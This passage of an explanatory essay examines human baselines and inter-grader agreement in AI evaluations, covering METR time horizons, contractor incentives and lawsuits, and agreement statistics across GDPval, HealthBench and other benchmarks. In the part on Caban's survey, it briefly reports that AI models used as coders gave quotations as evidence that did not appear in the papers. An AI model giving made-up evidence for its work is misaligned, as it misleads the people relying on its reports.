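where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into 50%, so the model succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*. If every task is really 40% longer than METR thought, every *h* also rises by 40%. The ratio between an old model's horizon and a new model's stays the same, and so does the doubling time.

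This protection fails if the error is larger for some task lengths than for others. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners, and asked METR for the data. If METR did, its estimates would make long tasks look too short compared with easy ones. They would then understate the horizons of newer models the most, because those models complete the long tasks, and true progress would be faster than the published rate.

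Who the contractors are may matter even more than how METR treats their failures. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR says top engineers would be faster than its baseliners, and its own maintainers were faster on the five internal issues. Hiring people who don't know the code therefore makes a model's horizon much longer than it would be if measured against insiders. Leaving out failures has the opposite effect, making horizons look too short for the average contractor.

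Contractors' success rates may also depend on their incentives. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing a model's reliability with that of METR's baseliners, instead of with a fixed 50%. A curve fitted to the baseliners' results suggests they would complete only 22% of 16-hour tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours, longer than theirs. The essay acknowledges that METR gives these success rates little weight because the contractors had poor incentives to finish long tasks, but argues that imperfect human data is still better than an arbitrary threshold. Its forecast of when models will overtake the baseliners at every task length depends heavily on how much those incentives mattered. The forecast is September 2026 with the 22% estimate, but April 2027 if better-motivated people would have completed 80% of 16-hour tasks.

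Better baselines would be expensive. The original study used more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours, and in METR's later data the longest time set by contractors was 18.5 hours. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two baselines for each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. At METR's advertised rates, the base pay would be $320,000, and bonuses would add another $320,000 if everyone succeeded. Failed attempts would raise the total, because METR would have to pay for them and hire more people to get the successes it needed.

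### Contractors who use AI

METR's baseliners could search the internet but could not use language models. The ban is necessary because a contractor who secretly uses one spoils the comparison between people and AI. If three people each take four hours and a fourth uses an AI to finish in one, the geometric mean of their times falls from four hours to 2.8. The bonuses also give contractors a financial reason to cheat. With the average still at four hours, the fourth contractor would collect $700 for an hour's work.

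To catch contractors using disallowed AI tools, METR recorded their screens and audio and had people review the recordings. Kwa and colleagues removed attempts in which contractors had used such tools, but they don't count these attempts separately, so the rate is unknown. A screen recording also wouldn't show a second computer or a phone.

The damage could be harder to spot among graders. Two people who paste the same trajectory into the same chatbot will probably give similar ratings, and their agreement will look like a sign of quality. The evaluation would then present the chatbot's ratings as human judgement. Managers can look for ratings that arrive faster than anyone could read the trajectory, or for explanations with nearly identical wording. They can also include items that popular models are known to get wrong. None of these signs is proof, because honest graders can read quickly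 or make the same mistake as a model. Stronger evidence would come from a call in which the contractor goes through the trajectory and defends the rating.

### Disputes over working conditions

In April 2026, contractors and others brought at least seven class actions against Mercor after a data breach at a third party. The suits allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. Plaintiffs also say that Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the data with clients, and trained AI models on recorded job interviews. SC Media reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor.

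Other disputes are about whether these workers are really contractors. A company normally has to pay payroll taxes and provide certain benefits for employees, but not for independent contractors. Koo's *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (2026) reports that a suit filed in Texas in May 2026 accuses Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 workers to avoid these obligations. Mercor asked the judge to send the case to arbitration, according to Morse's *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (2026). Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle a similar class action in San Francisco, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by the employment law firm King & Siegel.

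Courts deciding whether a contractor has been misclassified and is legally an employee look partly at how much control the company has over the work. Detailed instructions, compulsory training, fixed hours and close supervision can all make ratings more consistent, but they can also count as control. A firm that wants to keep its workers legally independent therefore has a reason to manage them less closely than good measurement requires.

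Unpaid training would threaten quality more directly. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Trainer / Tasker Misclassification* alleges that several companies don't pay for training time or cover expenses such as computers and internet access. The page is a partisan source, because the law firm is using it to find potential clients. If the allegation is true, contractors aren't paid for the time it takes to read a long rubric carefully, so they have good reason to skim it. Insecure work could have a similar effect, because people who expect a project to end next week have little reason to master its standards, and the project loses trained people when they leave.

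These effects are plausible but unproven. The lawsuits concern pay, worker classification and privacy, and none establishes that badly treated contractors gave worse ratings. Leaks are a clearer danger. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that AI systems don't train on them, but a breach at a vendor could expose such tasks along with workers' data. If a model had trained on the answers, even excellent graders could mistake memorized answers for ability.

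## How is agreement between graders measured?

To check whether trained contractors apply the same standard, an evaluator can have two of them grade the same items. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which both gave the same label. However, it can make nearly worthless ratings look good.

Suppose contractors A and B both judge the same 200 actions, accepting or rejecting each one. They give the same verdict on 160 of them, or 80%, and each accepts half of the actions:

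| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| A rejects | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Now suppose another pair, C and D, also agree on 160 of 200 actions, but each of them accepts 90%:

| | D accepts | D rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C accepts | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| C rejects | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Agreement is 80% in both tables, but C and D each reject 20 actions as bad, with no overlap. A researcher could not rely on either grader to show where the agent went wrong.

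Two people who each accepted 90% of actions at random would both accept 81% of them (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1). They would therefore agree 82% of the time, slightly more often than C and D.

Cohen's kappa, the most common correction for this, compares the observed agreement *P*ₒ with the agreement *P*ₑ that the two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

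κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

For A and B, *P*ₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. For C and D, *P*ₑ is 0.82, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Kappa is easier to understand in terms of disagreement, according to *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025). A and B disagreed on 20% of actions and random graders would disagree on 50%, so A and B disagreed 0.4 times as often as random graders would. C and D disagreed 1.1 times as often as random graders would.

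### Matching the measure to the design

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two fixed graders who both label every item, using categories with no order. Few evaluations meet all these conditions, and the rest need different measures.

If the labels have an order, some disagreements are worse than others, and weighted kappa takes this into account:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *e*ᵢⱼ)

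Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the share of items that the first grader labelled *i* and the second labelled *j*, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is zero when the labels match. Otherwise it is the distance between the labels on the scale (linear weights) or the square of that distance (quadratic weights).

AgentProcessBench, by Fan and colleagues, uses a scale on which a step is good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1). Suppose two graders label 100 steps on this scale, each calling 40 good, 20 neutral and 40 bad, and they agree on 80. Ordinary kappa is 0.69 however they disagree on the other 20. Quadratic weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, is 0.88 if one of the graders chose neutral in each of the 20, and 0.50 if all 20 were good against bad. AgentProcessBench reports an unweighted kappa of 0.767, which doesn't show how serious the disagreements were.

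The choice of weights is a judgement. With quadratic weights, a disagreement over whether a step was neutral or bad counts a quarter as much as one over whether it was good or bad. That may be wrong for an evaluator who mainly wants to catch bad steps.

Fleiss' kappa is for three or more graders per item and unordered labels. The graders can change from one item to the next, as they would in a pool of contractors, as long as the number per item stays the same. For each item *i*, it takes the share of pairs of graders who agree:

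*P*ᵢ = Σ *n*ᵢⱼ(*n*ᵢⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

where *n* is the number of graders per item and *n*ᵢⱼ is how many of them chose label *j*. If two graders accept an action and a third rejects it, one pair out of three agrees, so *P*ᵢ is 1/3. The average of *P*ᵢ over all items replaces *P*ₒ in the formula for kappa. *P*ₑ becomes the sum of the squares of each label's share of all the ratings.

An average over pairs can hide one unusual grader. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of babies' heart rates as normal or abnormal. Fleiss' kappa was 0.44 for all five, but 0.74 without one obstetrician who had called 60% of the recordings abnormal, compared with 30–45% for the others. A project with several graders should therefore check the agreement between each pair as well as the overall figure.

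Contractors skip items, run out of time and leave, so real data often has gaps. Krippendorff's alpha copes with these, and with any number of graders and any kind of scale. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

In Krippendorff's alpha, *D*ₒ is the average difference between two ratings of the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average difference between any two ratings in the data. For unordered labels, the difference is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For numerical scores, it is usually the square of the gap between them. The calculation leaves out any item with only one rating, because there is no second rating to compare. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) proposes alpha as the standard measure for all such work because of this flexibility.

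*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, treats alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two graders label everything. The two are usually close, but they can differ when one grader is harsher. Suppose one contractor accepts 160 of 200 actions and another accepts only 80, all among the first one's 160. They agree on 60% of actions. Cohen's kappa is 0.29, because it calculates chance agreement from each grader's own acceptance rate. Alpha pools the two rates, so the difference in severity lowers it to 0.17.

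For continuous scores, such as marks out of 100, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = *V*(items) / (*V*(items) + *V*(severity) + *V*(error))

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance (a measure of spread) in scores that comes from differences between items. Suppose those differences account for a variance of 60, differences in severity between graders for 15, and everything else for 25. The intraclass correlation is then 60/100, or 0.60. If only the ranking of the items matters, the evaluator can leave out severity, which gives 60/85, or 0.71. Both figures apply to a single grader's scores. For the average of several graders' scores, the evaluator divides the severity and error terms by the number of graders, so with three graders the first figure rises to 0.82.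 Readers can therefore learn little from a reported intraclass correlation unless they know which version it is.

An ordinary correlation cannot replace a measure of agreement because, as James points out, two graders can be perfectly correlated while one consistently scores lower. If one contractor gives every item ten points less than the other, their correlation is 1, but one may pass work that the other fails. Some projects write their own agreement formula, as OpenAI did for GDPval.

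### When one label dominates

Many statisticians object that kappa can be very low even when graders agree most of the time. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case much like that of C and D, where the graders usually agree, all their agreements are on one label, and kappa is negative.

Kappa can fall even when the graders are as accurate as before. Suppose two contractors each judge 90% of actions correctly, whether the action is good or bad, and make their mistakes independently. They agree 82% of the time. If half of the actions are good, their kappa is 0.64. If 90% are good, they still agree 82% of the time, but their kappa falls to 0.39. This is a problem for capability evaluations because better models produce a higher share of good actions. An evaluator who compared kappa across successive models might conclude that the graders were getting worse when only the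 models had changed.

However, the lower figure does reflect a real problem. When half of the actions are good, 90% of the actions each contractor rejects are bad. When 90% of the actions are good, only half of the rejected ones are bad, because there are many more good actions to reject by mistake. Kappa measures how well the ratings distinguish between the items in a particular set, and Vanbelle and colleagues explain that this is harder when most of the items are alike.

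The best-known alternative is AC1, devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, which for two labels is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall share of items accepted. This term is at most 0.5 and shrinks as one label becomes dominant, so AC1 then stays close to percent agreement. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, prefer it to kappa for that reason. For A and B, AC1 is 0.60, the same as kappa. For C and D, the chance term is 0.18 and AC1 is (0.80 − 0.18) / 0.82, or 0.76.

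So AC1 is higher for the pair who never rejected the same action, which makes it a poor choice for finding bad actions. It also depends on the share of good actions. For the two contractors who are right 90% of the time, AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.74 as that share goes from 50% to 90%. Critics also point out that the formula subtracts the disagreement expected by chance, rather than the agreement, from observed agreement.

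An older measure, Bennett's S, assumes that random graders would use every label equally often. With two labels, it equals 2*P*ₒ − 1, so it is 0.60 for both pairs and gives no information beyond percent agreement.

It is more informative to report agreement on each label separately. Agreement on rejections is twice the number of actions that both graders rejected, divided by the total number of rejections each of them made:

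| | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement on acceptances | 80% | 89% |
| Agreement on rejections | 80% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The 0% shows what is wrong with C and D's ratings. Vanbelle and colleagues advise publishing several measures, along with how often each grader used each label, so readers can see why a kappa is low.

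### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers often describe a kappa as "moderate" or "substantial". These labels come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Landis and Koch were analysing how two neurologists had used records to judge how likely patients in Winnipeg and New Orleans were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same one of four categories for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients. The kappas were about 0.21 and 0.30, which are both "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale. They called the scale's divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that one example.

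Krippendorff recommended stricter thresholds for content analysis, the systematic labelling of texts. He advised an alpha of at least 0.800 for reliable conclusions and at least 0.667 for tentative ones. The case for 0.800 goes back to his 1980 remark that correlations between hand-labelled variables tended to be insignificant when the labelling was less reliable than that. This is a reason to want reliable labels, but it doesn't show that an alpha of 0.79 is too low for deciding whether an agent can copy itself.

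Caban proposes three tiers for evaluations of AI agents, depending on how the result will be used:

| Scale | Statistic | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | Below 0 poor; to 0.20 slight; to 0.40 fair; to 0.60 moderate; to 0.80 substantial; above 0.80 almost perfect |
| Krippendorff | Alpha | 0.667 for tentative conclusions; 0.800 for reliable ones |
| Caban | Alpha | 0.67 for exploratory tests of capability; 0.70 for scoring safety, bias, fairness or risk; 0.80 for decisions about deployment, compliance or regulation |

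Requiring more agreement when more depends on the result is sensible, but the exact thresholds are conventions. The lowest tier uses Krippendorff's minimum, and Caban admits that a similar cut-off of 0.70, for checking simulated users against real ones, is a round number set just above that minimum. If graders can't reach the threshold, Caban recommends treating this as a sign that what they are measuring needs a clearer definition, rather than lowering the threshold.

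Vanbelle and colleagues advise against verbal labels altogether, partly because researchers apply them to statistics they weren't designed for. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* gives an example from the diagnosis of personality disorders. For one pair of raters, the same data gave a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate" agreement) and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial" agreement), so a researcher could get the more favourable label by choosing AC1.

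### What agent evaluations report

Caban's survey, published in August 2026, looked at how 55 papers on evaluating agents, from 2022 to 2026, use these statistics. For each paper, Caban recorded which agreement statistic it reported, if any, how many graders there were and whether they changed, what kind of scale they used, and whether the statistic suited that design.

| What the paper reported | Papers |
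|---|---|
| No agreement statistic | 26 |
| A statistic that didn't suit the design | 11 |
| Percent agreement only | 5 |
| A suitable statistic, but no threshold or reason for choosing it | 2 |
| A suitable statistic, fully reported | 11 |

By this count, the agreement statistic was missing, mismatched or incomplete in 44 of the 55 papers (80%). Caban describes 26 of them as the papers with no chance-corrected statistic, but the five that gave only percent agreement also lacked one, which makes 31.

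One of those five is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for which 40 contractors ranked model outputs. They agreed with each other 72–77% of the time. Two people choosing the better of two outputs at random would agree half the time, so if the contractors' task was comparable, their kappa was only about 0.44 to 0.54. AgentProcessBench is among the 11 mismatched papers because it used unweighted kappa. Another four of the 11 measured a single model's consistency over repeated runs, treating each run as a different grader.

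The survey includes some papers that had no grader agreement to report, which weakens its result. Five of the 55, including James's guide, did no grading of their own. Without them, the failure rate is 39 out of 50, or 78%, which Caban considers the fairer figure. Other papers, such as the original SWE-bench paper, score models with code, so there is no second grader to disagree.

Caban also picked papers to illustrate particular practices instead of drawing them at random. Caban thinks this exaggerated the failure rate, because some groups of papers were included as examples of poor practice. But another group consisted of 11 benchmarks chosen because they did report formal agreement statistics. Nine of those passed, compared with only two of the other 44 papers. The selection could therefore have raised or lowered the failure rate, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about the field as a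 whole.

Caban was the only human coder. As a check, three AI models from different companies also coded all the papers, though 8–10% of the quotations they gave as evidence did not appear in the papers. The four coders agreed well on which statistic each paper had reported, with an alpha of 0.834. On whether the statistic suited the design, alpha was only 0.536, well below Caban's own minimum of 0.67, and the share of papers each coder failed ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. The count of papers with no statistic is therefore fairly reliable, but the 80% figure is one expert's opinion.

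A mismatch may also make little difference to the result. In the obstetricians' example, a version of Cohen's kappa extended to five graders gives 0.45, and Fleiss' kappa gives 0.44. Ignoring the order of a scale can change the result much more. In the earlier example, a kappa of 0.69 could have been 0.50 or 0.88 with weights. Reporting no agreement statistic, or an unweighted one for an ordered scale, is more worrying than the choice of kappa.

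### How many items need two graders?

Any of these figures is only an estimate, because the graders have judged a sample of the possible items. *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI*, a validation study from dentistry, uses a simple approximation for the margin on either side of kappa in a 95% confidence interval:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(*P*ₒ(1 − *P*ₒ) / (*n*(1 − *P*ₑ)²))

where *n* is the number of items that both graders judged. For A and B, the margin is 0.11, so their kappa of 0.60 has an interval from 0.49 to 0.71. Even after 200 actions, the evaluator can't tell whether their agreement is above or below Krippendorff's lower threshold. The approximation is no use for C and D, because their table has an empty cell.

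The same formula shows how many doubly graded items an evaluator would need if kappa were around 0.70:

| Margin | Each grader accepts half | Each grader accepts 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.20 | 49 | about 150 |
| ±0.10 | 196 | about 600 |
| ±0.05 | 784 | about 2,400 |

*Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* also gives a sample size of 784 for the balanced case. The required samples are about three times as large when graders accept 90% of items, because there are so few rejections to compare. At $50 an hour and 15 minutes an item, having a second contractor grade 200 items would cost $2,500, and 600 items would cost $7,500.

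When the labels are balanced, about 200 items, each scored by two graders, is a reasonable minimum. That is enough to distinguish a kappa of 0.60 from one of 0.80, but far too few to separate Caban's two lower tiers, 0.67 and 0.70. With a measured kappa of 0.70, an evaluator would need about 1,800 such items for the whole confidence interval to lie above 0.667.

With more graders, a study needs fewer items to estimate agreement precisely, but it can need more ratings in total. Vanbelle and colleagues calculated how many items it would take to estimate a percent agreement of 80% to within five percentage points, if about a third of the items were abnormal. Three graders would need 144 items, or 432 ratings, while eight would need 95 items, or 760 ratings. However, the larger panel gives a better idea of how other graders from the same pool would behave.

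Vanbelle and colleagues warn that several common statistics packages calculate a standard error that is valid only for testing whether kappa is zero. Confidence intervals based on it tend to be too narrow, which makes kappa look more precise than it is. Simple formulas also become unreliable with two graders and fewer than 30 items, or when agreement is above about 0.90. When agreement is that high, a safer method is the bootstrap, which recalculates kappa on thousands of random resamples of the data and measures how much it varies.

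All of these calculations assume that the items are independent, but steps from the same trajectory are not. The 8,509 steps in AgentProcessBench came from only 1,000 trajectories. The margin on its kappa of 0.767 would be about 0.014 if the steps were independent, and about 0.04 if each trajectory provided only as much information as a single independent step. An evaluator can estimate the actual margin by resampling whole trajectories instead of individual steps.

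## How far do expert graders agree in practice?

OpenAI hired experienced professionals to judge work from their own fields, with plenty of time to do it, for GDPval, a test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and journalism. Such graders ought to agree better than most. Their agreement was 70.8%, which is weaker than it seems.

### Professionals comparing finished work

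*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) required experts to have at least four years' experience in their occupation, and they had 14 on average. They also needed a record of recognition, promotion and management, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants to write tasks.

Each task came from an expert's real work and took a professional about seven hours on average. At first, OpenAI's researchers reviewed every task to find the experts who consistently wrote good ones. They trained those experts as reviewers, and the best reviewers became lead reviewers, who found, mentored and promoted others. Every task went through at least three human reviews.

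This promotion system controlled the quality of the tasks but not of the grades. OpenAI brought in additional experts from each occupation to grade the solutions, and someone who is good at spotting unrealistic tasks isn't necessarily good at choosing between two good solutions.

For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, graders saw the request, any reference files, and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They ranked the work and explained their ranking in detail. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI ran each model three times on each task and had three experts grade each result against a human professional's work. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which would take one person about a year of full-time work.

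The grading was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but left the style and content unchanged. OpenAI's own models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts who recognised a model might have graded it differently, and if they shared an opinion of it, recognising it could have raised their agreement.

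### What 70.8% means

An expert's grade counted as 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two grades *H*₁ and *H*₂ of the same piece of work, OpenAI defined agreement as the mean of:

1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

A pair of expert graders scores 1 if their verdicts match, 0 if they are opposite, and 0.5 if only one grader calls a tie. OpenAI averaged these scores over all pairs for each piece of work, then over all the pieces.

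OpenAI's formula is the observed agreement in a linearly weighted kappa, so it lacks only the correction for chance. Patwardhan and colleagues considered the usual statistics, such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, "less directly applicable" because the grades have an order, but weighted kappa and the ordinal form of alpha are designed for ordered grades.

As an illustration, suppose experts preferred the human's work 45% of the time, called a tie 10% of the time, and preferred the model's work 45% of the time. Two experts grading at random would give opposite verdicts 40.5% of the time (2 × 0.45 × 0.45). Exactly one would call a tie 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The average gap between their grades would be 0.405 + 0.5 × 0.18, or 0.495, so chance alone would produce agreement of 50.5%. The corrected figure is then:

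(0.708 − 0.505) / 0.495 ≈ 0.41

The real shares differed between models and were probably less even. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, and the others did worse. If the shares were 60%, 10% and 30%, the corrected figure would be 0.35.

Some of the disagreements were large. If 10% of grades were ties, at most 20% of pairs could contain exactly one tie, and those pairs would account for no more than 0.10 of the average gap of 0.292. The rest of the gap must come from pairs in which one expert preferred the model's work and the other preferred the human's, which means at least 19% of all pairs.

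A follow-up exercise supports the same conclusion. OpenAI asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's work was in comparisons it had lost. They judged it better than the human's in 23% of their ratings and bad or catastrophic in about 29%. Their most common verdict was that it was acceptable but weaker than the human's. Many of the original graders had therefore been choosing between two usable pieces of work.

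Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) presented a later version of *GDPval* at the International Conference on Learning Representations. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has its own adaptation, GDPval-AA. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a single AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, did the grading in the first edition. Human experts didn't produce those scores, so OpenAI's 70.8% figure doesn't show how reliable they are. The second edition, from June 2026, changed the scale so that human experts' work scores about 1,000.

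### Maintainers reviewing changes their projects had accepted

In a study published in March 2026, METR tested code maintainers' judgements against decisions their own projects had already made. It recruited four maintainers by cold email, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, all widely used Python projects. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

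The maintainers reviewed the 296 AI-written changes on GitHub, where they normally work, using private copies of the code as it stood when the problem arose. For each change, they decided whether to accept it or ask for revisions, and gave their main reason if they asked for revisions. They also estimated how close the change was to being acceptable, from 0 to 100%, and how confident they were.

METR acknowledged that the graders might guess from the style who or what had written a change. The graders often saw several attempts at the same problem, but always in separate batches. METR found no sign that they became harsher or more lenient from one batch to the next.

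The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. Only one maintainer reviewed each change, and even the two from scikit-learn divided the work between them, so neither the 68% nor any other figure in the study measures how often two maintainers would agree today.

Cohen's kappa is also uninformative here. Because the projects had accepted all 47 changes, the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance both equal the maintainers' acceptance rate, 68%. Kappa is therefore zero, and it would still be zero if the maintainers had accepted 30% or 95% of the changes.

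The baseline shows that a maintainer's refusal, under these conditions, is weak evidence that a change was unfit to merge. Maintainers may have refused changes that had already been merged because of random inconsistency, the lack of automated checks, or shifts in their projects' standards over the years. But some may have recognised changes that their project had merged, which would have raised the acceptance rate.

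The baseline also doesn't measure how often maintainers make the opposite mistake of accepting bad work, because METR included no human-written changes that the projects had rejected.

With only 47 changes, the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, even if each decision was independent. METR divides models' scores by this baseline, so an adjusted score of 50% could be from 42% to 62% within that margin.

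Most of the refused changes were close to acceptable, since the maintainers judged about 85% of the human changes to be at least 80% of the way there.

### Agreement when almost everything fails

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher agreement, at 94.4%. The test is built from 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture and game development. Three graders independently compared each piece of AI work with the original freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work, taking 11.4 minutes on average.

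However, the best agent in that study completed only 2.5% of the projects, so graders could agree most of the time by rejecting everything. Individual graders probably accepted slightly more than the final results show, because two rejections could outvote one acceptance. If each grader accepted 4%, for example, they would agree 92.3% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.27.

With the same kappa of 0.27, raw agreement would be much lower for a model that succeeded more often. If graders accepted 40% of its work, for example, they would agree only 52% of the time by chance, and their raw agreement would fall from 94% to about 65%.

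Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall because AI work would become more complex, and they suggested using more experienced graders and giving them more time. Those measures may well help, but some of the fall would happen even if graders remained just as accurate, because "no" would no longer be the right answer in almost every case.

Graders in the same project also judged which of two AIs had come closer to completing a job, with "equally close" as a third option. They gave the same answer 56.9% of the time and opposite answers only 5.9% of the time. If both figures are shares of pairs of graders, then in the remaining 37.2% only one grader called a tie. GDPval's formula would count those pairs as half agreement, making the total 75.5%. That is higher than GDPval's own 70.8%, although the unadjusted 56.9% is lower.

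### Narrow questions with low agreement

HealthBench tests the medical advice that AI models give. Its physicians decided whether an answer met a specific written criterion, rather than judging its overall quality. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians.

HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had two graders. Since 77% of their answers were "yes", two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). That implies a kappa of roughly 0.36, no better than the estimate for GDPval. HealthBench reports physician agreement of 55–75%, which seems inconsistent with a 22.5% disagreement rate. The likely explanation is that this figure is a macro F1 score, which gives the rarer "no" answers as much weight as the common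 "yes" ones.

A few unusually harsh or lenient physicians accounted for little of the disagreement. Differences in severity explained only 2.4% of the variation in the answers, and removing seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The criteria differed in how often answers met them, but explained at most 6.9% of the variation in disagreement.

Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *SteuerLLM*, found low agreement even on single legal statements. They split German tax law exam answers into such statements, each with a reference solution and a fixed number of points. Three people with a background in tax law graded 20 statements from AI-written answers. All three gave the same score on only 3 of the 20, and the intraclass correlation was 0.37. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a precise reference answer doesn't settle how much credit a partly correct answer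 deserves.

### Two cases of near-perfect agreement

*WebArena Verified* audits and repairs the 812 tasks in WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on websites. For four of the websites, one person labelled each task for faults, such as ambiguous instructions, and a second relabelled it without seeing the first person's answers. Caban reports that kappa was 0.83 overall, and between 0.81 and 0.85 on each site. Because the labels were about faults in the test, these figures don't show how well the two people would have agreed on whether an agent had succeeded.

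*Hippo* (2026), a paper on agents that improve with experience, gives more direct evidence on that question. Two people checked 200 records of web agents and agreed on 195, with a kappa of 0.95. The researchers had chosen the records so that an AI judge had given each of its two labels to exactly half. This kept chance agreement near 50%, the level at which disagreements lower kappa least. If 95% of the records had belonged under the same label, five disagreements would have lowered kappa to about 0.74.

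Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the other extreme in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*. They asked AI models to plan a study using genetic data to predict which lung cancer patients would respond to immunotherapy. Two experts, who didn't know which model had produced what, scored all 21 results on a seven-point scale. The intraclass correlation for overall quality was −0.15.

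An estimated share of variance can be negative, even though the true share can't, when two experts' scores for the same piece of work differ more than scores for different pieces do. The experts' scores were 0.67 points apart on average. That was more than the 0.39-point advantage Yao and colleagues found for agents with a package of research skills, so they treated the advantage as something to investigate further.

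The table compares these results with those for InstructGPT, whose contractors ranked model outputs in 2022. Values marked "est." come from the rough calculations above, not from published statistics.

| Source | What graders judged | Graders per item | Published agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Which output was better | Not comparable | 72–77% | 0.44–0.54 (est.) |
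| Patwardhan and colleagues | Whether a model's work beat a professional's | 3 | 70.8%, with half credit for one tie | 0.35–0.41 (est.) |
| METR's maintainers | Whether to accept a code change | 1 | 68% of previously merged changes | Cannot be calculated |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Whether a client would accept the work | 3 | 94.4% | 0.27 (est.) |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether an answer met one criterion | Usually 2 | 77.5% | 0.36 (est.) |
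| Wind and colleagues | Credit for one legal statement | 3 | All three agreed on 3 of 20 | 0.37 |
| *WebArena Verified* | Faults in the test's own tasks | 2 | Kappa only | 0.83 |
| *Hippo* | One of two labels for an agent's run | 2 | 97.5% | 0.95 |
| Yao and colleagues | Overall quality out of seven | 2 | Average gap of 0.67 points | −0.15 |

### Do narrower questions produce more agreement?

At first sight, graders seem to agree on narrow, checkable questions and disagree about overall quality. The two highest corrected figures come from labelling of tasks and of agents' runs, and the lowest comes from scoring the quality of research plans. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) also fits this pattern. It asked 52 AI experts how far current AI could automate particular work tasks, which calls for a broad judgement. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.54, even though extra reviews had kept the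 ratings for each task close together.

But HealthBench and the tax law exam don't fit this pattern. Both used narrow questions, and their corrected agreement was about as low as GDPval's. The Remote Labor Index doesn't fit either, at least on raw agreement, because its 94.4% was for a broad judgement of the whole piece of work. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed rubrics and found them inadequate, because a design could meet every listed requirement and still look unprofessional.

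Agreement may depend more on whether graders can look up the answer than on how narrow the question is. Graders can disagree about whether a very specific legal statement deserves one point or two, but anyone who opens an agent's output file can see whether it is blank.

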